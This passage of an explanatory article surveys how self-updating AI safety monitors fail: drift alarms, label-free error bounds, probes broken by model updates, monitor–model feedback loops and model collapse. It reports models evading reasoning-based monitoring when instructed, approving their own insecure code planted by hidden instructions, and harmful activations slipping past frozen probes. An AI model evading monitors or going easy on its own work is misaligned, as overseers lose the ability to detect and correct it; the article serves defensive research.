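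Each new case gets a score for how surprising it is, such as the size of the model's error. The test then computes p, roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so p is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A bettor who suspects a change starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by a payoff that depends on p. Any payoff is allowed if it is never negative and averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1. One that rewards surprises is 1/(2√p):

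| p | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Four scores in a row with p = 0.04 would multiply the bettor's wealth by 2.5⁴, or about 39. Such streaks are rare in unchanged traffic, and the bettor's average wealth stays at 1.

The alarm goes off when wealth reaches a level c. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, says that if the game is fair,

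P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20, which happens with probability q. Stopping leaves the average at 1. The bettor has at least 20 with probability q and at least 0 otherwise, so the average is at least 20q. Since the average is 1, q is at most 1/20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off by mistake.

The game is fair only if every ordering of the cases is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. Independent cases from an unchanging source satisfy it. The test is meant to detect drift, which breaks exchangeability, but any tendency of neighbouring cases to resemble each other breaks it too. If one user tries 30 versions of the same odd prompt in an afternoon, the scores form a streak and the bettor profits from it. The alarm would then correctly indicate that the order mattered, although the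 monitor might be as accurate as ever.

A score based on a safety monitor's errors needs correct labels, most of which never arrive. Without them, the score has to come from something like confidence or distance, as in Sandoval and Topcu's alarm, and even a valid test can then show only that this substitute has changed.

### An alarm that shares its data with the updates

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied what happens when the same errors drive both a model's updates and its alarm. Their models forecast time series and are not safety monitors, but the study is the closest available test of a system that uses one stream of feedback both to adapt and to check itself.

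The team used three pretrained forecasting models and five public data series, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. Each model predicts the next 96 values of a series and stays fixed. An adapter, a small filter on top of the model, corrects each of the 96 predictions with a separate slope and intercept, and adjusts these when the true values arrive. The score for a forecast is the sum of its squared errors, each divided by the variance the adapter predicts for it. The alarm ranks each score against the previous 250 and goes off when the bettor's wealth reaches 20.

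The alarm went off in all 135 runs on data with no added disturbance, between 18 and 1,340 times per run. Ville's inequality doesn't strictly cover this version of the test, which forgets old scores and resets the wealth after each alarm. Han and colleagues therefore also ran the textbook version on 180 sets of saved scores. It crossed the threshold in all 180. If the scores had been exchangeable, it would have crossed in at most nine on average.

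Real series change, so some of these alarms may have been justified. The clearest evidence comes from a simulation in which the team knew that nothing had changed. Consecutive forecasts cover almost the same period. If one predicts hours 1 to 96, the next predicts hours 2 to 97, so they share 95 true values. A single unusual hour therefore raises up to 96 scores in a row. With the payoff above, four moderately surprising scores are enough to trigger an alarm. If the errors are random, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96, so neighbouring scores are nearly identical.

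Han and colleagues compared overlapping labels with labels that used new random noise for every forecast. The table shows how many of 60 runs crossed the threshold in the textbook version, where Ville's inequality would allow three on average. Each range covers three sets of random tie-breaks.

| | Fresh noise for each forecast | Overlapping labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scores computed with the true model | 2 or 3 | 58 or 59 |
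| Scores computed while the adapter learns | 1 or 2 | 54 or 55 |

The first row involves no learning, so overlap alone can break the guarantee. Using only every 96th forecast removes the overlap, and the team proved that this restores the guarantee when the scores come from the true model. With a learning adapter, it reduces the number of alarms, but there is no proof that it restores the guarantee. On the real series, using every 96th score cut the share of crossings from 63 to 3 per cent when true values arrived immediately, and from 67 to 4 per cent when they arrived late. Each comparison used equal numbers of scores, so the drop was not just a result of having less data.

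### Alarms without any adaptation

Frozen models also set off false alarms on real series, so the adapter alone does not explain them. When the team scored the errors of the frozen forecasts, with no adapter running, the wealth crossed the threshold in all 45 runs. With a scale that followed the last 250 steps, it crossed in 39 of 45.

A frozen model's forecasts overlap just as much as an adapted one's. Its errors are also correlated over time, for instance when it underestimates electricity use throughout a cold week. Han and colleagues removed the direct overlap by scoring only one of the 96 predictions at a time. Between 21 and all 90 of the runs still crossed the threshold, depending on which prediction they scored. They conclude that on four of the five series the scores were dependent before any adaptation. On the weather series, the adapter added much more dependence.

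Adaptation alone can also cause false alarms. In another simulation without drift, the adapter kept updating its estimate of how noisy the series was. While this estimate settled, the average score rose gradually from 90.2 to 96.1. Each new score was then higher than most earlier ones, and the alarm went off in all 60 runs. It still did so after the team shuffled the data, which removes any real drift. Fixing the noise estimate reduced the false alarms to between one and three runs, and a longer warm-up before the alarm started eliminated them. Retraining a monitor could cause the same problem, because the new version may score prompts on a slightly different scale even if it ranks them no worse.

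### What the adapter hid

Han and colleagues found the opposite failure when they added a lasting change to the series and ran a related betting detector on the errors of the frozen and adapted models. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors but in none of the 45 on the adapted model's errors. It also raised none in that time in the matching runs without the change. The adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps, while the frozen model's scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level at step 2,000.

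The alarm's silence on the adapted errors may have been correct. The adapter learned from true values, and on four of the five series its error after the change was between 16 and 73 per cent of the frozen model's, so there was less error to report. On the weather series, its error was between 2 and 323 times as large as the frozen model's. The same silence would be much weaker evidence of accuracy in a self-trained monitor. Its "errors" are differences from its own labels, and these shrink as it learns to reproduce the labels, whether or not the labels are correct.

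Over a whole run, the adapter usually did worse than the frozen model. Han and colleagues compared the two on all 15 combinations of model and series, under two realistic schedules for when true values arrive. The adapter lost in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and its median error was 34 per cent higher under one schedule and 60 per cent higher under the other. It won 12 of 15 when it received the true values immediately, which is impossible in practice because they lie in the future. Presumably the adapter helps after a large change but follows noise the rest of the time. A different adaptation method beat the frozen models on all 12 combinations outside the weather series, so the result doesn't apply to adaptation in general.

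The response to an alarm can also do damage. Of 450 runs of the full system with immediate feedback, some with corrupted data, the team's safety limit stopped 60 because the error had grown too large. Removing one part of the response, a reset that greatly increased the adapter's uncertainty about what it had learned, reduced this to one run. If a monitor rolled back or retrained itself after every false alarm, those responses might likewise do it more harm than the drift.

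How much of this carries over depends on the monitor. Ville's inequality requires a fair game in any field, and some monitors reuse data in a similar way. One that rescores a whole conversation after every message uses most of the same text each time, and the detector of Qian and colleagues averages over the last ten prompts, so consecutive averages share nine prompts. A monitor that scores separate prompts from different users has no such overlap, though exploits that arrive in bursts could still produce streaks. The numbers shouldn't be carried over, because they come mainly from one adapter on five series, most of the repeated runs used the same data with different random seeds, and the comparison of alarms on frozen and adapted errors was an exploratory follow-up.

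### Allowing for an expected change

A test can raise fewer unnecessary alarms if it accounts for harmless changes in the traffic. Suppose a monitor has 100 past scores, 80 from English prompts and 20 from Spanish ones, and the Spanish scores are all higher because Spanish is harder for the monitor. Then all new prompts are in Spanish. A new prompt with a score in the middle of the Spanish range has ten of the 100 past scores above it, so p is 0.1, and a long series of such prompts would set off the alarm. Prinster and colleagues weight each past case by how much more or less common such cases have become. The English prompts get a weight of zero, so the new prompt is compared with only the 20 Spanish scores. Ten of those are above it, and p is 0.5, which is unremarkable.

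The system runs two tests side by side. The first uses only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they change. The second uses correct labels and raises an alarm if the model's errors remain surprising after reweighting. If only the second test is triggered, the inputs look the same but the correct answers have probably changed, as they would after a policy change. No test without labels could detect this.

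The weighted test detected a change in the right answers after an average of 116 cases on medical spending data, 190 on bicycle hire data and 173 on superconductor data. A method that tracks the model's loss directly, with the same 1 per cent limit on false alarms, took 537, 603 and 803 cases. The weighting helps the test avoid alarms about mild changes in the inputs, but it doesn't explain the difference in speed, because an unweighted version was about as fast.

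These results assume a fixed model, a correct label for every new case and accurate weights. After publication, Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample to their main theorem with only three observations. They had to add the condition that the next case may depend on which cases have appeared so far, but not on their order. The change doesn't affect their experiments, but attackers who respond to whatever a monitor blocked most recently would break the condition.

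### Estimating errors without labels

If only the base rate changes, an operator can calculate the new one without labels. A monitor with a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags 2.88 per cent of traffic when 2 per cent of it is harmful. If it starts flagging 10.4 per cent, the base rate must have risen to (0.104 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 10 per cent. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies how to detect such changes as they happen. It assumes that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. A new exploit that the monitor doesn't recognise violates this assumption, and hardly changes the share of traffic flagged.

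Amoukou and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They train a second model to predict how large the first model's error will be on each case, and flag the cases with the highest predictions. The second model can be quite inaccurate as long as it tends to rank large errors above small ones. At any time,

share of large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake

The first term on the right is the share of traffic that the second model flags, which can be measured without labels. The second term, the share flagged by mistake, requires labels, so the method measures it once on the original labelled data and assumes that it won't rise. Suppose the second model flags 5 per cent of the original traffic, 3 percentage points of it by mistake. If it later flags 12 per cent and the assumption holds, at least 9 per cent of the first model's verdicts must be wrong. The actual test also subtracts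 margins for sampling error.

This gives a guarantee about false alarms but none about missed failures. If neither model recognises an exploit that makes up 10 per cent of traffic, the share flagged stays at 5 per cent and the calculation still shows only that at least 2 per cent of verdicts are wrong. For a monitor, the second model would have to use different evidence from the first, or both would probably miss the same exploits.

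In tests with artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83 per cent of harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its detections were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67 per cent, and 41 per cent of its detections were false. Each version was judged against what it would have detected with the true errors, so the shifts they were supposed to detect differed somewhat. To test natural shifts, Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from US census data for one state in 2014 and applied them to other places and later years. The method detected only 48 per cent of these harmful shifts, but only 1.9 per cent of its detections were false.

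Schirmer and colleagues extend this approach to models that adapt while in use. They replace the second model with the adapting model's own uncertainty, and they address the risk shown by the probe example with a set of 1,000 labelled examples from before the drift. After every update, the new model classifies these examples again, and the method chooses the uncertainty threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If an update lowers the model's uncertainty about everything, the threshold falls too.

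When severe noise was added to images, this alarm went off in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, and it stayed silent on unaltered images. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label. It could probably do so because of the old labelled examples. A collapsed model gets nearly all of them wrong, and the new threshold then marks nearly everything as doubtful. The old examples would not reveal the failure of a monitor that still handles old prompts well but misses a new exploit.

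The formal limit of 20 per cent on false alarms holds only if right answers marked as doubtful increase, relative to the original data, by no more than wrong answers left unmarked. This condition was met in nearly all the experiments, but checking it requires labels, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge. The alarm also failed under severe noise with methods that adapt only the model's final layer, because one step in those methods made the uncertainty of different images too similar. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class instead worked better. An operator who retrains only a probe or a classification head might have the same problem and, without labels, might not find out.

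### Comparing each input with fixed examples

A more cautious system can give up on estimating accuracy and simply hold back whatever looks unfamiliar. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, added such a check to four detectors that distinguish genuine recordings from synthetic speech. The detectors themselves stay fixed. Each turns a recording into a vector z of 1,024 numbers, and the check compares z with two clouds of training examples, one genuine and one fake:

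d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the centre of a cloud and Σ describes its spread, so a given distance counts for more in a direction where the training examples vary little. The system smooths Σ heavily because directions with almost no variation would otherwise dominate. A recording is close to a cloud if it lies within the distance from the centre that contains 95 per cent of the cloud's own members. The system accepts the detector's result when a recording is close to exactly one cloud, and sends the recording to a reviewer when it is close to both or neither.

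In every test, fewer than 1 per cent of fakes then passed as genuine without review. The largest improvement was on a collection of real-world recordings, where the share of fakes accepted by the detector fell from 61.72 per cent to 0.02 per cent. But the system sent 79.5 per cent of that collection to reviewers. Sending the same share at random would have left roughly 12.7 per cent of the fakes accepted, so the check did far better than chance. In another test, the system referred 99.7 per cent of recordings and left 0.15 per cent of the fakes accepted, only slightly better than the roughly 0.18 per cent that random referral would have left.

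The four detectors' checks referred between 18 and 81 per cent of test recordings, even when these came from the same benchmark as the training data. Prokeš and colleagues found that genuine speech had also drifted, partly because of different audio compression, and that some of it had moved into the region of known fakes. The check accepts a detector's verdict on such recordings, so it can leave false alarms uncorrected. Chatbot traffic would probably cause similar problems, because harmless users keep finding new things to ask.

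The approach depends on training examples that represent both classes well. A self-updating monitor would also need to recompute both clouds of vectors after each update, because retraining changes the vectors. Using the original labelled examples for this would be safe, but if the operator added recent traffic labelled by the monitor itself, each missed exploit would extend the harmless cloud towards future exploits.

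### What an out-of-date reference can reveal

A frozen reference helps because it doesn't inherit the mistakes of later updates. In the probe example, a frozen copy would still give the variant a score of 0.55 after the updated probe had lowered it to 0.46. The two verdicts would differ, and someone could investigate. Both versions would miss the original exploit, though, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

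As the frozen copy gets older, successful updates also make the updated monitor disagree with it more often. In the final month of the jailbreak experiment by Piet and colleagues, the detector that never retrained caught 94.5 per cent of jailbreaks and the self-trained one caught 99.7 per cent, so they must have disagreed on at least 5.2 per cent of jailbreaks. In the long malware test where ADAPT discarded its original labels, a frozen detector and an updated one diverged because the updates had done harm. Without labels, an operator can't tell whether such disagreement means the updates have helped or done harm.

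In the forecasting study, the true values always arrived and showed how wrong the frozen model had become. A safety monitor's frozen copy has no such feedback, but its scores are still useful for noticing that traffic has changed, since at least their scale stays the same.

Reviewers can compare an updated monitor with its frozen copy by labeling only the prompts on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 10,000 prompts, and reviewers find that the updated monitor is right on 90 of those and the frozen copy on the other 30. The two are both right or both wrong on all the remaining prompts, so the updated monitor made exactly 60 fewer mistakes. Reviewers should count missed attacks and false alarms separately. The comparison doesn't show how many attacks both versions missed, and finding those still takes random audits or a different kind of detector.

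When there are too many disagreements with the original to check, the operator can add a newer reference, such as the last version that passed an audit. The original is still worth keeping, because small losses between recent versions can add up.

### A test for safety monitors

None of these studies tested whether label-free alarms can catch a self-trained safety monitor as it fails. An experiment could test this with dated prompts that people have already labelled, and hide the labels from the monitor and the alarms. Some monitors would start with plenty of human labels and should stay accurate. Others would start with too few, or would receive wrong labels for every early copy of certain exploits. Researchers would record when each monitor's true positive rate fell by, say, 5 points, and which alarms had gone off by then. They would need to compare alarms based on the updated monitor,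 on a frozen copy and on a small random audit.

The healthy monitors matter as much as the failing ones, because their traffic drifts too and an alarm should not go off if they still work well. Repeating the healthy monitors' runs with the prompts in random order would help explain any false alarms. False alarms that persisted would come from the updates themselves, as they did in the forecasting simulation, and those that disappeared would come from bursts or drift in the traffic.

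To show with 95 per cent confidence that an alarm goes off by mistake in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, a test would need 59 healthy runs with no false alarms. Each run would have to use different traffic, because repeating the same prompts with a new random seed doesn't count as a new history. *JailbreaksOverTime* is too small to provide 59 such runs. The most informative failures would be exploits that the updated monitor and its frozen copy both let through with high confidence. If only the random audit detected these exploits, better label-free alarms could reduce the number of audits but not replace them.

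## What happens when the monitored model changes too

Developers sometimes replace or fine-tune the model behind a chatbot, and a monitor that worked well on the old version may not work well on the new one. Most of the studies described so far keep the monitored model fixed, so they don't address this problem.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, explains that developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, and that the model learns nothing from its users before the next version. Under continual learning, the model would instead adjust its weights while people use it. The essay imagines a coding assistant that refuses risky requests. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less, even if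 nobody attacks it. After six months, its monitor would be watching a system that nobody had tested. In January 2026, the essay described continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most advanced models, but ordinary updates can already break some monitors.

### When a probe's inputs change their meaning

A text classifier is fairly well protected from an update to the monitored model, because it reads the same language whichever model wrote the text. A probe reads activations, and training can rearrange them without changing how the model behaves. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activations (3, 0), a harmless one produces (−3, 0), and the probe uses only the first number as its score. If the new version produces (0, 3) and (0, −3), its later layers can learn to use the second number, so that the chatbot's replies stay the same while the probe gives both prompts a score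 of 0.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated changes of this kind in a workshop paper, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and recorded the activations of two small Qwen models at the end of each comment. They scaled each set of activations, a vector called an embedding, to length 1 and trained a linear classifier on 7,000 of them. Then they disturbed the embeddings of 2,000 test comments by increasing amounts without retraining the classifier.

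Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. The classifier started at 85 to 90 per cent and lost little while the size of the disturbance, σ, stayed below 0.01. At 0.02 and above, it did about as well as guessing. Confidence would again have been a poor warning sign, because its average fell only from 85 to 73 per cent, and the classifier was more than 80 per cent confident in 72 per cent of its wrong classifications.

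With σ = 0.02, one of the methods Sahoo and colleagues use turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree they describe. It adds random noise of that size to each of 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. Another method adds the same small vector to every embedding. This raises or lowers all the scores by almost the same amount, so it should hardly affect the AUC, yet the paper reports a collapse there too, which is hard to explain.

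None of the disturbances came from a real update, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Random noise scatters similar prompts, but a real update would probably tend to move them together because the new version applies the same weights to every prompt.

### Tests on real updates

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes for harmful requests on real successors of four models. Each model had a chat version from its own developer and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the unchanged probes fell by at most 1.1 points and rose by at most 2.7 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words.

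The probes keep working partly because a moderate turn leaves most of the signal in place. If the activations (3, 0) turn by 30 degrees, they become (2.6, 1.5), and a probe that uses only the first number still gives a clearly positive score. In a simple model with two round clouds of prompts, a turn of θ leaves cos θ of the separation between the classes. That predicts 82 to 86 per cent for the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Tsatsos suggests that some of the turn was in directions that the probes do not use.

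This complicates Oxford AIGI's proposal to require a new test whenever a model moves a certain distance from the version evaluators examined. The distance would have to reflect what the monitor uses, since the angles in Tsatsos's experiment did not predict the change in accuracy.

Other updates did more damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran 2,520 tests with two models, four kinds of probe and up to twelve kinds of update. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the AUC by 5 points or more in only 1.9 per cent of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, did so in about 43 per cent. The damage also depended on the probe's task. Across all updates, the AUC fell by that much in 57 per cent of tests of probes for private information, 36 per cent for harmful requests and 8 per cent for a probe trained on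 XSTest. Duan's results roughly agree with Tsatsos's on XSTest, the only dataset they share and the one on which large drops were least common.

A probe's layer also affects how well it works after the model changes. *NeuroFilter* (2026) applied privacy probes from Qwen 2.5 7B to the chat version of the same model. Probes at most layers lost accuracy, but those at several later layers kept it. Tsatsos and Duan probably got different results partly because Tsatsos used layers that had worked well on the original model, while Duan averaged over six fixed depths.

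### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

An update can also make a probe's threshold wrong without changing how the probe ranks prompts. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with an average of 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The probe flags any score above 2.33. The table shows what happens if an update shifts every score by the same amount.

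| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 15.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Every score falls by 1.3 | 0.01% | 64.4% | 99.8% |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can change a probe's false positive rate substantially with little change in its AUC. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and ran 18 tests on 16 public model updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The AUC changed by no more than 0.58 points in any test.

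A self-updating probe would train its next version on the wrong labels this error produces, even though nothing about the users had changed. At a false positive rate of 15.12 per cent, 9,800 harmless prompts in a week would produce about 1,480 wrong "harmful" labels. If the week also contained 200 harmful prompts and the probe flagged them all, 88 per cent of its "harmful" labels would be wrong.

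Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold. This restored the false positive rate in the nine tests where they checked this remedy first. The operator needs no new labels for this, but should do it before the probe labels any more traffic. The operator can also refit the probe if they have kept the original labelled text, since the labels remain valid when only the activations have changed.

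Duan tested a method that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones. It repaired all 111 damaged cases Duan tried, but a case counted as repaired if the method recovered just half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 70 per cent. When Shire and Kim applied two such maps, both preserved the ranking but often changed the false positive rate. With one of the maps, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

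A probe can also use inputs that are less likely to change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each example by its angles to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. If u and v are the activations for an example and an anchor, the angle is

arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

An update that rotated all activations in the same way would leave every angle unchanged. After a real update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model once, without labelling them. These probes can also transfer between unrelated models, with some loss of accuracy. On one safety dataset, their AUC was 94.9 per cent on the model that supplied the training data and 86.4 per cent on others. Bakker and Louizos report that the probes withstand updates better than ordinary probes, but that transfer sometimes fails even when a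 newly trained probe could have found the signal.

### A monitor that chooses the model's training data

In all these tests, the monitored model's update did not depend on the monitor. But an operator may fine-tune a chatbot on its own past replies after removing those the monitor flagged. The updated chatbot then produces new replies, the monitor labels them and retrains on those labels, and the cycle repeats. Each system's mistakes now affect the other's training data.

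Suppose the chatbot gives 100,000 replies per round, of which 2,000 are harmful. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the 1,800 that belong to a familiar kind and none of the 200 that belong to an unfamiliar kind. The operator replaces each flagged reply with a harmless one, and the next version of the chatbot reproduces the mix in its training data exactly. (The figures are invented, and the monitor raises no false alarms.)

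| Round | Familiar harmful replies | Unfamiliar harmful replies | Flagged | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,800 | 200 | 1,710 | 85.5% |
| Second | 90 | 200 | 86 | 29.5% |
| Third | 5 | 200 | 4 | 2.1% |

The loop cuts harmful replies by about 90 per cent, but the monitor misses nearly all of those that remain. The operator sees flagged replies fall from 1,710 to 4, which looks like complete success. The monitor's true positive rate falls sharply even though the monitor has not changed. Each round also adds 200 wrong labels to its retraining data and hardly any new examples of harm.

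*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies the interaction between model and monitor more directly by fine-tuning a model against a probe of its own activations. When the probe stayed frozen, the activations for harmful replies moved across its boundary, so it stopped detecting them. When the probe was also updated or retrained during fine-tuning, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, far more than in Tsatsos's comparison. A newly trained probe could still find the harmful signal in the activations. A probe trained only on its own labels might not, because it would label harmful replies "harmless" once their activations crossed its boundary.

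### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a theory of predictions that change what they predict, as in the hospital examples described earlier. They ask whether a model that retrains on the data resulting from its own predictions ever stops changing. Their theorem guarantees that it does if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model, so when the model's parameters change, the data move by at most ε times as much. γ is the smallest curvature of the loss that training minimises. A larger γ means the loss rises more steeply as the parameters move away from their single best value. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

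A monitor with a single parameter θ shows how this works. Let θ be its estimate of the share of security questions that are harmful, and suppose the true share μ is 10 per cent. The chatbot trains on the monitor's labels, so a higher estimate makes it refuse more of these questions, and the operator's records count some of the refusals as harmful requests. The recorded share is μ + εθ. If retraining minimises the squared error, the new estimate equals the recorded share:

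θ(new) = μ + εθ(old)

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1.

| | Estimate if ε = 0.5 | Estimate if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one update | 15% | 20% |
| After two updates | 17.5% | 30% |
| After three updates | 18.75% | 40% |
| In the end | 20% | 100% |

With ε = 0.5, the estimate approaches μ/(1 − ε), which is twice the true share, and the remaining distance halves at each update. At that value, the monitor's estimate matches its records and further retraining changes nothing. With ε = 1, the estimate rises by 10 points at every update until it reaches its maximum.

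A monitor can therefore settle without being accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which retraining can settle on only one model, and that model has the highest loss when each possible model is judged on the data it would produce. In that example, retraining is certain to reach this model if ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

Real monitors often fall outside the theorem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there is no guarantee if any of the theorem's conditions fails. A linear probe with suitable regularisation can meet the curvature condition, but a deep network generally doesn't. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption can fail when the chatbot learns too, since the same monitor may then receive different replies in March and in June.

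### Replacing or accumulating the data

The chatbot trains on text that earlier versions of it wrote, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality model collapse. How bad it gets depends largely on whether each round's data replace the earlier data or add to them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, summarises proofs that the error grows without limit when data are replaced but not when they accumulate.

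Estimating a single average shows why. An estimate from n examples with variance s² has a random error with variance s²/n. If each new model trains only on n outputs of the previous one, every round adds another error of that size, and the total after T rounds is

T × s²/n

If the data accumulate, the new batch in round t makes up only 1/t of the training set, so its error shifts the estimate by only 1/t as much. The total is then

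(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) × s²/n

which never exceeds 1.65 × s²/n. After 100 rounds, the error variance is 100 times its original size under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation.

Accumulating data works because random errors partly cancel, but a monitor's mistakes tend to go in the same direction every round. Suppose the filter shifts each new batch by a small amount δ from the model that produced it. By the hundredth round, the estimate has moved by 99δ if each batch replaces the earlier data, and by δ(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2δ, if each batch is added to it. The drift under accumulation is much smaller, but it also grows without limit if the loop continues. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

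Accumulation doesn't always work, even without a monitor's bias. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others collapse anyway. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data stops a model from improving further.

Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* describes a decline that continues until a model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. A chatbot could meet that second definition and still work well.

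*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines accumulation with outside labels. In each round, its method generates many possible instructions, selects a fixed number and has a strong labeller answer them. It then adds these examples to all the earlier data and fine-tunes the original base model again on the full set. A chatbot's operator could do something similar, provided the labeller didn't share the monitor's blind spots.

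### Models that judge their own work

The monitor and the chatbot may also come from the same model. Coding assistants, for example, often review the code they have just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten language models on reviewing code and on judging the risk of actions such as sending an email. The study showed a model the same work either as part of its own earlier output or as something a user had submitted in a new conversation.

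The models were more lenient when the work appeared as their own. On programming problems, a model rating code in a new conversation scored the working solution above the faulty one in 99 per cent of pairs (the AUC). This fell to 92 per cent when it rated code from its previous turn, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. The main reason was that models rated their faulty code higher, while their ratings of working code rose less. In another test, hidden instructions led the model to write insecure code, and it was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as its own.

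The bias depended mostly on where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias by itself. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

When a monitor is built from the same model as the chatbot, the easiest precaution is to run it in a separate conversation. The 99 per cent result came from the same model that had written the code, so sharing a model does not necessarily make a monitor ineffective, though it may cause other problems. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models preferred familiar text, and even text by related models. If an operator fine-tunes the chatbot and its monitor from the same new base model at every update, both may acquire the same gaps at the same time.

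The bias also affects outside checks. Khullar and colleagues found that it was much weaker, or absent, when models judged work by other models or by people. A monitor that passes a test on a fixed collection of such work may therefore do worse on replies from the chatbot it monitors, so an operator should also test it on recent replies from the chatbot's current version.

A new model version may also be harder to monitor in ways that are difficult to fix by changing the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Still, a monitor that relies on written reasoning could become less accurate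 when Astra replaces Sol.

### An experiment in which both sides learn

Each of these lines of research leaves out part of the loop. The studies of real updates change the model but not the monitor's training data, and the work on model collapse has no monitor. Training against probes comes closest, but it is meant to make a model safer, not to study a monitor that learns from its own labels.

A fuller experiment could run a small open model for ten rounds. In each round, the model would answer new prompts, the monitor would label the replies, the model would fine-tune on the replies that passed, and the monitor would retrain on its own labels. Researchers would also run monitors that stayed frozen or retrained on correct labels, and models that stayed frozen or fine-tuned on an equal number of unfiltered replies, for nine combinations of monitor and model. The unfiltered runs would separate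 the effect of the monitor's choices from the effect of training on a model's own outputs.

People would label a random sample of replies in every round, and neither the monitor nor the model would train on these labels. If filtering worked, the samples would soon contain too few harmful replies to measure the monitor's true positive rate, so the researchers would also need replies to a fixed set of prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the original model and, in later rounds, replies to new kinds of attack.

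They should report the model's rate of harmful replies separately from the monitor's accuracy, because the invented example above shows that one can improve while the other gets much worse. They could also test the first and last monitors on replies from the first and last models. If the last monitor did badly even on the first model's replies, self-training would have damaged it. If it did well on those but badly on the last model's replies, the model would have changed in ways the monitor could not detect. If the monitor is a probe, training a new probe on audit labels would show whether the last model's activations still contained the signal.

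Auditing 600 replies per round for each of nine combinations over ten rounds would require 54,000 labels, or 900 hours at a minute each, so a judge model would probably do most of the labeling. The judge should come from a different model family than the monitor and the chatbot, and it should stay fixed for all ten rounds.
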